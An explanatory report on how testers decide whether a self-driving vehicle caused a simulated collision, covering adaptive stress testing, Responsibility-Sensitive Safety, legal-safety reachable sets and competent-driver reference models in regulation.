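# Attributing fault in autonomous vehicle testing: why collisions that were not the vehicle's fault are hard to exclude

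## Why testers want to exclude collisions the vehicle did not cause

Fault attribution in autonomous vehicle testing means deciding, for each collision in a test, whether the self-driving vehicle was to blame. Much of this testing happens in simulators, which *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes as the industry's de facto choice before road tests. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so a test fleet would have to drive enormous distances to support a statistical claim about safety, whereas engineers can produce such moments on demand in a simulator. But they learn nothing about the vehicle from many of the resulting collisions. If a simulated pedestrian walks into the side of a stopped car, for example, that counts as a collision, but it is hard to see what change to the car's software would have prevented it. Engineers looking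 for defects would like to exclude such cases, so they need a fault rule, meaning any procedure that labels a collision as the vehicle's fault or not.

### Scenarios and specifications

Testers call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle. In the benchmark from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), the driving software under test controls only this vehicle, while traffic models or recordings control everyone else. A scenario is a road layout, a starting state and the behavior of the other road users over a stretch of time. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes it as a sequence of scenes, each a snapshot. Running the scenario produces a trajectory, a record of where every road user was and how fast each was moving. One scenario can produce many trajectories because the ego vehicle's decisions are not part of it.

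To tell a good trajectory from a bad one, testers need a specification, a precise statement of what the vehicle must or must not do. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain that engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. One of their examples comes from aviation:

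$$\Box_{[0,\infty]}\,\neg(d_h < 500 \wedge d_v < 100)$$

The box means "at all times", so the formula requires that two aircraft never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. For a car, the simplest counterpart is $\Box(d > 0)$, where $d$ is the gap between the ego vehicle and the nearest road user. A computer can check this on any trajectory and can also measure how narrowly the vehicle complied. But the formula is violated whether the car drives into a pedestrian or a pedestrian runs into the car, because $d$ falls to zero in both cases.

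### Sampling and searching

Sampling is one of two broad ways to find violations with a simulator. The tester draws the behavior of the other road users from a probability model, runs the simulation, checks the trajectory, and repeats. The share of runs that fail estimates how often the vehicle would fail in the traffic that the model describes. The drawback is that a mature system rarely fails, so sampling needs many runs to find a failure. A failure that happens once in a million runs takes a million runs, on average, to appear.

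When testers search for failures, an optimization algorithm chooses the disturbances, which are everything outside the ego vehicle's control, such as a pedestrian's acceleration, another car's steering, and sensor errors. It uses the result of each run to choose the next disturbances, often guided by how close the ego vehicle came to hitting something. An overview from the Stanford AI Lab describes the algorithm as an adversary that disturbs the environment to try to make the system fail.

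Searching finds failures much faster than sampling, but a much larger share of the collisions it finds are not the vehicle's fault. A sampler returns collisions in roughly the proportions in which the traffic model produces them. A search algorithm controls the other road users, and often the easiest way to produce a collision is to steer one of them into the ego vehicle. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many domains a failure can almost always be reached. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the center line too late for anyone to avoid it. They therefore looked for the most likely failure, so that the search would favor more ordinary failures over a far-fetched swerve.

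### How adaptive stress testing works

The method, adaptive stress testing, began in aviation, where Lee and several of the same colleagues used it to look for near mid-air collisions in prototypes of a new collision avoidance system for aircraft. It needs a simulator $S$, a set $E$ of simulator states that count as failures (for instance, every state in which the car touches a pedestrian), and a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total reward. One run goes like this:

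1. The algorithm resets the simulator to its starting state.
2. It picks an action for the environment, such as a small change in the pedestrian's speed together with some sensor error.
3. The simulator applies the action, lets the ego vehicle respond and moves forward one time step. It returns the probability of that action and a flag showing whether the new state is in $E$.
4. The algorithm collects a reward and picks the next action, until the run reaches $E$ or the time limit.

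The algorithm adjusts its choices over many runs. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) defines the aim as maximizing $P(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t)$, the probability of the whole path of states and actions, subject to the path ending in $E$.

The reward is zero, the highest possible, for reaching $E$, and a very large penalty for running out of time without a failure. Every other step earns a penalty that grows as the chosen action becomes less probable, ideally the logarithm of its probability. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the path's probability, so more probable paths score higher. For example, a path of two steps with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 scores log(0.05), about −3.0, while one with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 scores log(0.2), about −1.6. If the time-out penalty is large enough, any path that ends in a collision scores higher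 than any path that doesn't, and the most probable collision path scores highest.

The probability of the most likely failure path is an upper bound on the probability of every other single failure path. This holds only if the models of the other road users are accurate and the algorithm has not settled on a local optimum, and Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer warn about both. The reward does not account for blame. If the method is to account for it, the natural place is the definition of $E$.

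### The crosswalk study

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied to cars a method previously used on aircraft. In the study, first presented in 2018, a single car approaches a crosswalk on a two-lane neighborhood road, with a desired speed of 25 miles per hour and no other traffic. The car runs a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. The modified formula leaves out pedestrians on the sidewalk and treats the nearest one in the road as the vehicle ahead, so the car stops at the crosswalk. The researchers knowingly used a car that drives unsafely, and said so, because they wanted to find out whether the search could expose bad driving.

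At each time step, the search sets six numbers per pedestrian: two components of acceleration and four errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. In the pedestrian model, people on average hold their course, so a sharp turn or sudden burst of speed greatly reduces the reward. The set $E$ contains collisions of any kind. A run that ends without one receives a penalty of 10,000 points plus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian. The distance term guides early attempts to bring the pedestrian closer to the car.

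The team tried two learning algorithms, deep reinforcement learning and Monte Carlo tree search, on three starting positions. Deep reinforcement learning found more likely paths in all three, and the table gives its scores. A score closer to zero means a more likely path.

| Scenario | Starting position | Score | Whom the researchers blamed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One pedestrian, 2 m from the center of the near lane | −62 | Pedestrian |
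| 2 | One pedestrian, 4 m from the center of the near lane | −1.7 | Vehicle |
| 3 | Two pedestrians, one on each side of the road | −52 | Pedestrian |

In scenario 1, the pedestrian walked into the road and turned toward the car. Under Monte Carlo tree search, the turn was exaggerated, with the pedestrian nearly stopping and then angling hard into the car. One of the two pedestrians in scenario 3 behaved similarly. The pedestrian in scenario 2 did almost nothing unusual. Anyone who kept walking from that starting point would meet the car, and the car did not respond until the pedestrian had stepped off the curb, which left it very little time.

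The designers could respond to Scenario 2 by making the car take account of people beyond the curb. They had nothing to fix after the other two scenarios, because "pedestrians sometimes turn and walk into cars" is not a fact about the driving software.

The scores suggest that likelihood alone can separate some of the collisions the vehicle caused from those it did not. The collision that exposed the defect was by far the most likely, because it required so little odd behavior from the pedestrian. But the algorithm returns the most likely collision from each starting position, even if it is contrived, and from positions 1 and 3 that was a pedestrian turning into the car.

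The researchers judged fault from their own reading of the paths, without a written rule. They do not report rerunning scenarios 1 and 3 with a more attentive driver to see whether the collisions would still happen. The car could not see the sidewalk in any of the three scenarios. Someone who expects drivers to slow down for a person standing at the curb might have assigned fault differently.

They proposed keeping the search unchanged and restricting $E$ to collisions for which the vehicle was responsible. This is hard to implement because the simulator has to decide whether a state belongs to $E$ at every step of every run. The deep learning search alone used between 800,000 and a million steps per scenario, too many for a human to judge. Koren and colleagues concluded that the definition would need formal models of responsibility for various road situations, and left that to future work.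 They pointed to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's 2017 mathematical model of safe distances and required reactions. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) then used RSS to select collisions.

### How common the problem is

Other ways of generating dangerous scenarios have the same problem. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that counting collisions alone mixes real defects with collisions that no reasonable driver could have avoided. They used counterfactual replay to check collisions from three earlier methods. They kept the other vehicle's path fixed, had a model of a careful and competent driver control the ego vehicle's speed, and checked whether the collision still happened. The model driver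 avoided 7.3% of the collisions from a generator called STRIVE, 21.1% of those from a rule-based method called Bezier-CAT and 44.8% of those from SafeSim. It failed to avoid more than half of each method's collisions, so by this test those collisions were not evidence against the vehicle.

Those shares are probably too low, because the model driver can only brake and never steers. Some of the unavoidable collisions were also physically unrealistic. In the Bezier-CAT runs, the attacking vehicle exceeded limits on acceleration, jerk or sideways force in 73% of time steps on average. The shares also depend on the reference used to judge fault, so a count of at-fault collisions means little unless its author states the fault rule. Replacing the first driver model with a Japanese one raises the Bezier-CAT share to 36.4%, while replacing it with RSS lowers the share to 15.0%.

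Testers exclude such collisions anyway, sometimes with rough rules. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) estimates fault from the ego vehicle's speed at contact and the side on which the other vehicle touched it. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents a generator of collisions in which the ego vehicle is at fault, on the grounds that these test its planning software more effectively. It treats a predominance of frontal impacts as characteristic of such collisions. In the benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, an at-fault collision reduces the score for a scenario to zero. But the fault label doesn't affect that score, because any collision ends the run, and a run that ends before the ego vehicle reaches its goal also scores zero.

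### Four meanings of fault

People who write about these collisions use "fault" in at least four senses, and a vehicle can be at fault in one sense but not in another.

Fault can mean causing the collision. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Philip Koopman imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder than human drivers expect, so they keep hitting it from behind. The braking is a cause of those crashes, since gentler braking would have prevented them, but one could still say that none of them was the robotaxi's fault.

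Being at fault can mean breaking a traffic rule. *The AV Blame Game* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian who crosses mid-block, which pedestrians are not supposed to do. In some US states the driver must still make every reasonable effort to stop, so both parties may have broken a rule in the same collision.

A third meaning is failing to do what a competent driver would have done. Suppose another car cuts in ahead, leaving enough room for an attentive driver to brake, and the ego vehicle brakes late and hits it. The other driver created the danger and may have broken the law, but the ego vehicle still failed to meet this standard. The verdict on scenario 2 of the crosswalk study fits this meaning best, because a competent driver watches the sidewalk.

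Finally, a court might hold a manufacturer legally liable for a crash that a human driver caused, if the injured party can show that a better design would have avoided it. Such a ruling can take years, so testers can't use it to label collisions in a simulator.

There are four views on whether testers can have a workable fault rule and whether they should use one. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* argues that fault needs a mathematical formula, because rules of thumb such as blaming whoever hits from behind do not always hold. Supporters of reference driver models say that a collision is the vehicle's fault if a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. Others give each road user a share of the responsibility instead of a yes-or-no label. *The AV Blame Game* defends the fourth view, that every collision counts, because a vehicle that crashes twice as often as human drivers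 is twice as dangerous even if each crash can be shown to be someone else's fault.

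## The view that fault can be defined by a formula

A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can have other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, leaving it no way to escape if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, use this example in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* to argue that nobody can guarantee that a self-driving car on the road will never be in a collision. But they argue that a manufacturer could guarantee that its cars will never cause one. Proving this requires a definition of fault that is set before any collision happens and is precise enough for mathematics. They propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as that definition.

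The alternative is to show statistically that a car is safe, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think this takes far too long. By their estimate, human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, and the public will expect machines to do a thousand times better. Testing for that would take a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and would have to start again whenever engineers change the planning software. They think simulation doesn't solve this, because a simulator that matches reality for one version of the software may not match it for the next. For example, the new version might do something odd that confuses human drivers but not the simulated ones.

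Supporters of a formula also argue that it would reduce legal uncertainty. Under the duty of care in tort law, anyone whose actions could harm others must take reasonable care. Courts decide what counts as reasonable one accident at a time, so a manufacturer can't look it up in advance. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, regards this uncertainty about liability as a major obstacle to large-scale deployment of automated vehicles. A formula would define reasonable care beforehand, at least among people who had agreed to it, and would apply to every manufacturer's vehicles alike. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes RSS as a contract that treats each vehicle as a black box, so nobody has to inspect the software to apply it.

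RSS appeals to testers because a computer can check its conditions. The basic conditions depend only on quantities that a simulator already has, such as positions and speeds. Hasuo points out that the margin by which a car satisfies the conditions can also serve as a safety score, which a search algorithm could use to look for violations.

### Five rules and a safe distance

RSS starts from five rules that most drivers would recognize:

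1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if another road user fails to give it.
4. Take care where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid a collision without causing another, do so.

The rules need mathematics because simple versions of them can assign fault to the wrong car. If two cars are climbing a hill and the one in front rolls backward into the other, most people would blame the car in front. But the rear car would be at fault under a plausible reading of the first rule, "whoever hits from behind is at fault."

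To make the first rule precise, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin with two cars in a single lane, neither of which ever reverses. The follower is at a safe distance if it could stop in time even if the leader suddenly braked at $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$, the hardest braking the model allows for. The calculation assumes that the follower accelerates at $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$ throughout its response time $\rho$, then brakes at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$, the weakest braking it may use in an emergency.

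The formula follows from the physics of constant acceleration. Let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the front car.

- During its response time, the follower speeds up from $v_r$ to $u = v_r + \rho\, a_{\max,\text{accel}}$. It covers $D_1 = \rho\,(v_r+u)/2$, which is its average speed multiplied by the time.
- It then brakes to a stop over a distance of $D_2 = u^2 / 2a_{\min,\text{brake}}$.
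- The leader comes to a stop over a distance of $D_3 = v_f^2 / 2a_{\max,\text{brake}}$.

The gap has to cover the difference between the follower's total and the leader's:

$$d_{\min} = \max\{0,\; D_1 + D_2 - D_3\}$$

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, which is enough to detect any earlier collision as long as the follower brakes more gently than the leader. If the two cars ever have the same speed, the leader is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

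Take two cars that are both doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), with an acceleration of 2 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s². With a response time of 1 second, the follower covers 21 m before it brakes, by which time it is doing 22 m/s, and then another 60.5 m. The leader needs 25 m. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

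| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 56.5 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 0.3 s | 34.1 m |
| Follower holds its speed during the response time | 45.0 m |
| Leader can brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Leader can stop instantly | 81.5 m |

Hasuo gives 2, 4 and 8 m/s² as example values, together with the response time of 0.3 seconds.

### The proof that a careful follower never hits the car ahead

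When the gap is smaller than $d_{\min}$, the situation is dangerous, and RSS requires the follower to brake or steer in what it calls a proper response. For the first $\rho$ seconds, the follower may do anything except accelerate harder than $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$. After that, it must brake at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car must not start moving while the situation is dangerous. The leader's only duty is to brake no harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$.

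Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a following car that always responds properly never hits the car ahead. They divide the drive into stretches that begin and end safely, and show that no stretch contains a collision.

1. The follower starts from rest. It may set off only if the situation is safe, so the first stretch begins safely.
2. Suppose a stretch begins safely. Before the cars can touch, the gap has to fall below $d_{\min}$. If it never does, there is no collision and the proof is finished.
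3. Otherwise there is a first dangerous moment, $t_b$. At that moment the gap has only just reached $d_{\min}$, which by definition is enough for a follower who responds properly to stop without touching the leader.
4. The response ends when the gap is safe again or when the follower has stopped. If the follower has stopped, it waits until it can safely set off. Either way, the next stretch begins safely, and the argument returns to step 2.

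The proof depends on the leader never reversing or braking harder than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. The follower must always respond within $\rho$ seconds, have brakes that always deliver at least $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$, and know the gap and both speeds. Hasuo adds that $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ must be smaller than $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$, or the argument about the smallest gap fails.

If everyone on the road satisfied the assumptions and responded properly, nobody would hit the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this collision-free world "utopia" and extend the proof to several lanes and to junctions. It follows that if a collision happens, somebody must have broken a rule or an assumption, and a computer can assign fault by checking the trajectory to find out who.

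### From danger to responsibility

On a road with several lanes, cars can also collide sideways. RSS similarly defines a safe sideways distance as one that leaves the cars at least a small margin apart if both drift toward each other during the response time and then brake their sideways motion. A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, because a collision requires both. The proper response then depends on which distance became unsafe last.

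This is how RSS handles reckless cutting in. Suppose two cars are side by side in neighboring lanes, already too close lengthwise. If one drifts toward the other, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so the proper response is to stop drifting. A driver who keeps drifting breaks the rule, even if the other car hits theirs from behind.

Under RSS, one route at a junction has priority, and a car on the other route must be able to stop before it enters the junction. A traffic light only determines which route has priority, so a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough room to stop.

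Pedestrians also have routes and priorities. If someone standing in a residential street has a response time of half a second and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², the safe distance is 50 cm, and a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may assume that the pedestrian will wait. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car isn't responsible for hitting them.

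By definition, a road user is responsible for a collision if it did not comply with the proper response. More than one road user can be responsible. At least one always is when all road users can see each other, but a blocked view can lead to a collision for which nobody is clearly responsible.

In the crosswalk study, RSS would replace the researchers' judgment of fault with a decision about who has priority. If pedestrians have priority at that crosswalk, the car in scenario 2, which ignored the pedestrian on the sidewalk, is responsible because it should have been able to stop short of the pedestrian's route and failed to brake in time. If the car had a green light, the same trajectory could make the pedestrian responsible.

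The choice of parameters can also change the verdict. Suppose one car is following 45 m behind another, both travelling at a steady 20 m/s. With a response time of 1 second, the safe distance is 56.5 m, so the follower is breaking the rule by not braking. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, the safe distance is 40.4 m and the follower complies.

If the leader brakes at 12 m/s², which is harder than the model allows, the situation becomes dangerous 0.16 seconds later under the half-second setting. The follower may then wait another half second before braking at 4 m/s². If it does exactly that, it hits the stopped leader at a little over 3 m/s. By the rules given so far, only the leader is responsible under the half-second setting, while both are responsible under the one-second setting. A tester who kept only at-fault collisions would keep or discard this trajectory depending on the response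 time.

### The duty to avoid other people's collisions

The fifth rule changes that verdict again. If another road user has failed to respond properly, the ego vehicle must do more than the basic response whenever a legal evasive maneuver exists. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define such a maneuver as a planned path over some time $T$ that meets three conditions:

- The ego vehicle doesn't collide with the offender during $T$, and the situation is no longer dangerous at the end. For this calculation, the offender keeps its present acceleration, or brakes to a stop if it is already braking.
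- When the maneuver begins, it satisfies the ego vehicle's basic duties toward everyone else.
- It stays within the limits on acceleration and braking.

In the example above, the follower braked at 4 m/s². If it had braked at 4.2 m/s² from the same moment, it would have stopped just under a meter short of the leader. If nobody was close behind, the follower had a duty to brake that much harder, so it is responsible under the half-second setting too.

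The evasive duty makes a large difference to how fault is assigned in the collisions that search algorithms find. When an algorithm steers another car sideways into the ego vehicle's lane, the basic rules require only that the ego vehicle not move toward it. If the ego vehicle complies, a collision is entirely the other car's responsibility. Under the evasive duty, the ego vehicle shares the responsibility if it could have braked or moved over safely. This seems right, since a car that does nothing while another drifts into it has a defect that engineers would want to know about.

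But the duty to take evasive action also makes the fault rule harder to apply. A tester can calculate the safe distance with one line of arithmetic, but has to search through possible paths to find out whether an evasive maneuver existed. The result of that search depends on the choice of $T$ and on the assumption that the offender keeps its present acceleration. RSS also doesn't require a maneuver that would breach the ego vehicle's duties to a third party, even if the collision with the third party would be milder.

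### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because each one is an assumption about other people that drivers may rely on. Cautious values cover more of what can happen on the road but slow traffic. If $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$ were infinite, every driver would have to treat the car ahead as stationary, and the 56.5 m distance in the example would grow to 81.5 m. The values can differ between dry and icy roads, and between robots and humans, since robots usually respond faster.

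IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, addressed the question in its standard 2846, published in April 2022. In a presentation shortly before publication, IEEE (2022) defined behavior as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and happens at "a credible or measurable rate." The standard covers a few common situations, such as following another vehicle, meeting oncoming traffic, and approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each, it lists what a designer must make assumptions about, including other road users' speed, braking and response time.

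However, the standard expresses the assumptions as symbols. A designer must assume some upper limit on how hard the car ahead will brake, but the standard doesn't give the limit. The presentation cited only two numbers from existing regulations, both from rules on automated lane keeping. Germany let designers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations regulation treated any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency maneuver.

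Research doesn't settle the numbers either. In the literature the working group reviewed, a pedestrian's top speed was 1.8 m/s in a laboratory study of walking, 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers in one source and 12.4 m/s for a runner in others. Someone running at 12.4 m/s covers about 6 m in half a second, and a car that allowed for this could hardly drive past a sidewalk with people on it.

Others have since tried to supply the values. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to driving scenarios and expressed the results as numerical bounds on how other road users move. IEEE (2024) issued a recommended practice on choosing and validating values, and an amendment to the standard followed in 2025. IEEE's working group states that the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. The standard also doesn't set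 pass or fail criteria for particular scenarios. A fault rule could comply with IEEE 2846 and still use almost any response time in the table above.

### Checking the mathematics by computer

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand, and some are only sketches. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) rewrote the rules for a straight road in a form exact enough for a theorem prover, and found several inconsistencies while doing so. For example, the original safe distance is calculated as if each car had the other's exact speed at every moment, even though cars respond with a delay. Roohi and colleagues replaced the exact values with delayed observations. They then examined nine automatic verification tools and concluded that none could even express the problem.

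Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, went further by using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. In their model, the follower may choose any acceleration that the rules permit, so the proof covers every controller that obeys the rules. The main step is to show that the follower's stopping point always stays behind the leader's. They also proved the corresponding result for two cars driving toward each other in one lane, where both must brake.

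They also proved that the safe distance is the shortest possible, since with any smaller gap, some behavior within the assumptions leads to a collision. The formula adds no extra margin, so anyone who finds the distances too long has to dispute the assumptions. Strauss and Mitsch left sideways motion to future work. A car can change its sideways direction without stopping first, and their method doesn't carry over easily.

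They used the verified model to derive a monitor, a program that compares a simulated run with the rules. In one test, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun its proper response. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when braking would still have prevented the collision. Testers would find this alarm more useful than a fault label alone, because it shows where in the run to look for the defect.

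*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the proofs to intersections, with a framework that includes an algorithm for computing the conditions a safety proof needs. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Mansion and colleagues, 2024) uses the RSS distance to write the critical scenarios of an international standard in temporal logic. A computer can check such definitions against a recorded trajectory.

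Hasuo points out that part of RSS has no mathematical proof. A theorem can show that a car following the rule won't collide. Whether the car has thereby behaved responsibly is a question about the five informal rules, and Hasuo offers only an informal argument that it has. RSS is also meant to match people's understanding of the law, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support this with examples, not a proof.

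### Legal safety

A group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) takes its assumptions about other road users from traffic law. Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published the method in 2020 under the name legal safety, which means that the ego vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

The method computes where other road users could be. Consider a car doing 10 m/s that can accelerate at 4 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s². In three seconds it will have moved at least 6.25 m, if it brakes to a stop, and at most 48 m. If it has to respect a speed limit of 14 m/s, the maximum falls to 40 m. This range of positions is the car's reachable set. Each traffic rule that the car must obey removes part of the set, and the ego vehicle has to stay out of the rest.

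According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the software does this for every road user while the vehicle is driving, and looks three to six seconds ahead. The ego vehicle may only take a route if it foresees no collision on it and has an emergency maneuver ready. If traffic later blocks the route, the vehicle carries out that maneuver.

Exact calculations would take too long, so the researchers use simplified models of cars and pedestrians that can move more freely than real ones. The computed set always contains the true one and is larger, so the simplification can make the vehicle too cautious but can't cause it to miss a danger. In simulations based on recordings from drives in Munich, the software prevented accidents without making the vehicle drive worse, and it brought the vehicle to a safe stop in emergencies.

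In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff check each planned path during the drive because every traffic situation is different, and even after grouping similar ones there would be too many to verify beforehand. RSS avoids the same problem by giving each type of situation its own formula.

Legal safety also implies a fault rule, under which the ego vehicle is at fault if it hits someone who stayed within the legal reachable set. This rule needs fewer invented numbers than RSS because the law already sets some of them, such as speed limits. But the law rarely states how hard a driver may brake or how suddenly a pedestrian may turn, so the researchers still have to choose those limits. Someone also has to translate the traffic code into mathematics. And if the rule covers only lawful behavior, it excuses the ego vehicle whenever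 the other party broke the law, even if the ego vehicle could easily have stopped. RSS covers such cases with its evasive duty.

### Friction, uncertainty and caution

The most detailed criticism of RSS comes from a joint project with Intel, which then owned Mobileye. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) confirmed the safe-distance formula for common situations but found that it fails when the follower has better brakes than the leader. For example, with zero response time, a follower at 30 m/s braking at 8 m/s² needs 56.25 m to stop, and a leader at 20 m/s braking at 4 m/s² needs 50 m, so the formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 m. But the follower gains 12.5 m on the leader in the 2.5 seconds before their speeds are equal, so with a gap of 6.25 m it hits the leader in less than a second.

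This doesn't refute the original proof, which assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the car ahead. But it matters in practice because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher braking value for robotic cars, and anyone who sets that value above the one for the car ahead needs a different formula. Koopman and colleagues provide one that also checks the gap when the two cars' speeds are equal.

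Friction is harder to deal with. Braking depends on the tires, the road surface, the slope and whether the car is turning. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s with a response time of half a second, varying only how well each could brake, and got results from 1.4 m to 727 m. Using a single value that was safe on ice would keep cars more than half a kilometer apart even on a dry road.

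The car also has only estimates of these values. Sensors make errors, brakes overheat, and the car ahead may brake on a cleared strip of road while the tires of the car behind are on ice. An assumption such as "no car brakes harder than 1 g" might usually hold, but not always. For this reason, Koopman and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove a car safe in all real conditions and still have one that people want to use.

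One proposal is to divide the conditions in which a vehicle operates into many small domains, such as a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour. Within each domain the parameters have firm limits, so the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) proof holds. It remains uncertain whether the vehicle has correctly identified its domain. Its proponents admit that this may look like moving the uncertainty, but argue that it becomes easier to handle because the vehicle can use the weather report or the map to judge which domain is likely.

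These objections are weaker in a simulator than on the road, because the tester sets the friction and knows every position exactly. But the tester must still decide how to treat perception errors. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a vehicle which fails to detect the car ahead can't be sure of obeying even the first rule. A tester who applies RSS to the true positions will count the resulting collision as the vehicle's fault. This is reasonable if the vehicle's own software missed the car, but less reasonable if the search algorithm caused the error, as it could in the crosswalk study.

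Many engineers find the RSS distances too long. *ScenePilot* (2026), which presents a generator of dangerous scenarios, calls them intentionally conservative. It says this suits a vehicle in service but makes difficult tests harder to find. It uses a version in which both cars react instantly and brake as hard as they physically can. For two cars at the same speed with equally good brakes, this version gives a distance of zero, compared with 56.5 m in the example above. At distances between the two, RSS would already require braking but a collision is still physically avoidable.

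One reply is to fit the parameters to real traffic. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) describes earlier work that chose them using the highD dataset of recorded highway driving. This makes the distances more realistic but also ties the definition of fault to how people drive on those highways, including those who follow too closely. Another reply is to keep the strict rule and apply it rarely. In a design Hasuo describes, a complex controller normally drives the car, and a simple one takes over to carry out the proper response when an RSS condition is about to fail.

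### RSS in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use RSS widely, mostly as a ready-made definition of a safe distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle. The rules apply to all vehicles in principle, but the paper considers them only from the ego vehicle's side, because engineers don't control the others. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses the single-lane rule to calculate how far apart in time aircraft in urban air corridors should arrive at a waypoint. It notes that the rule offers a formal assurance of safety but no guarantee about traffic flow.

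The reachable-set approach is also in use. *SanDRA* (2025) presents a system in which a large language model proposes driving decisions and a verifier checks them. The verifier predicts the sets of positions other road users could lawfully occupy, and discards any decision that would take the ego vehicle into those positions or break its safe-distance rule. The system always has a fail-safe maneuver available.

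## The view that fault means doing worse than a competent driver

RSS and legal safety both require someone to write down what each road user must do in each type of situation. Supporters of reference driver models think testers can avoid much of this work by comparing the ego vehicle with a computer model of a careful and competent driver. Testers put the model driver in the ego vehicle's position and blame the ego vehicle only if the model driver avoids the collision.

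The competent-driver standard resembles the duty of care in tort law. Under it, the ego vehicle can be at fault even when someone else broke the rules first. Engineers also know that better driving could have prevented every collision they keep, because the model driver prevented it.

The main difficulty is defining a competent driver. A simulator needs numerical values for the driver's reaction time and braking limit, and in some collisions those values determine whether the vehicle is judged to be at fault.

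### The standard in regulation

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on highways. It sets some fixed limits, such as a minimum following distance of 26.7 m at 60 km/h. Where no specific rule applies, the system must keep risks at least as low as "a competent and careful human driver" could, according to the text reproduced by Lexploria, a legal research service. The regulation came into force on January 22, 2021, and UN treaty records list 57 parties. In 2022 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted an amendment that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

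An annex to the regulation describes two driver models for three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes unexpectedly. If the model driver avoids a collision, that collision counts as preventable and the automated system should avoid it too. Otherwise, the system only has to make the collision less severe. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) points out that the regulation offers the models only as guidance on which collisions are preventable.

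The United Kingdom put a similar standard into law with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The act requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it doesn't specify a driver model. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027.

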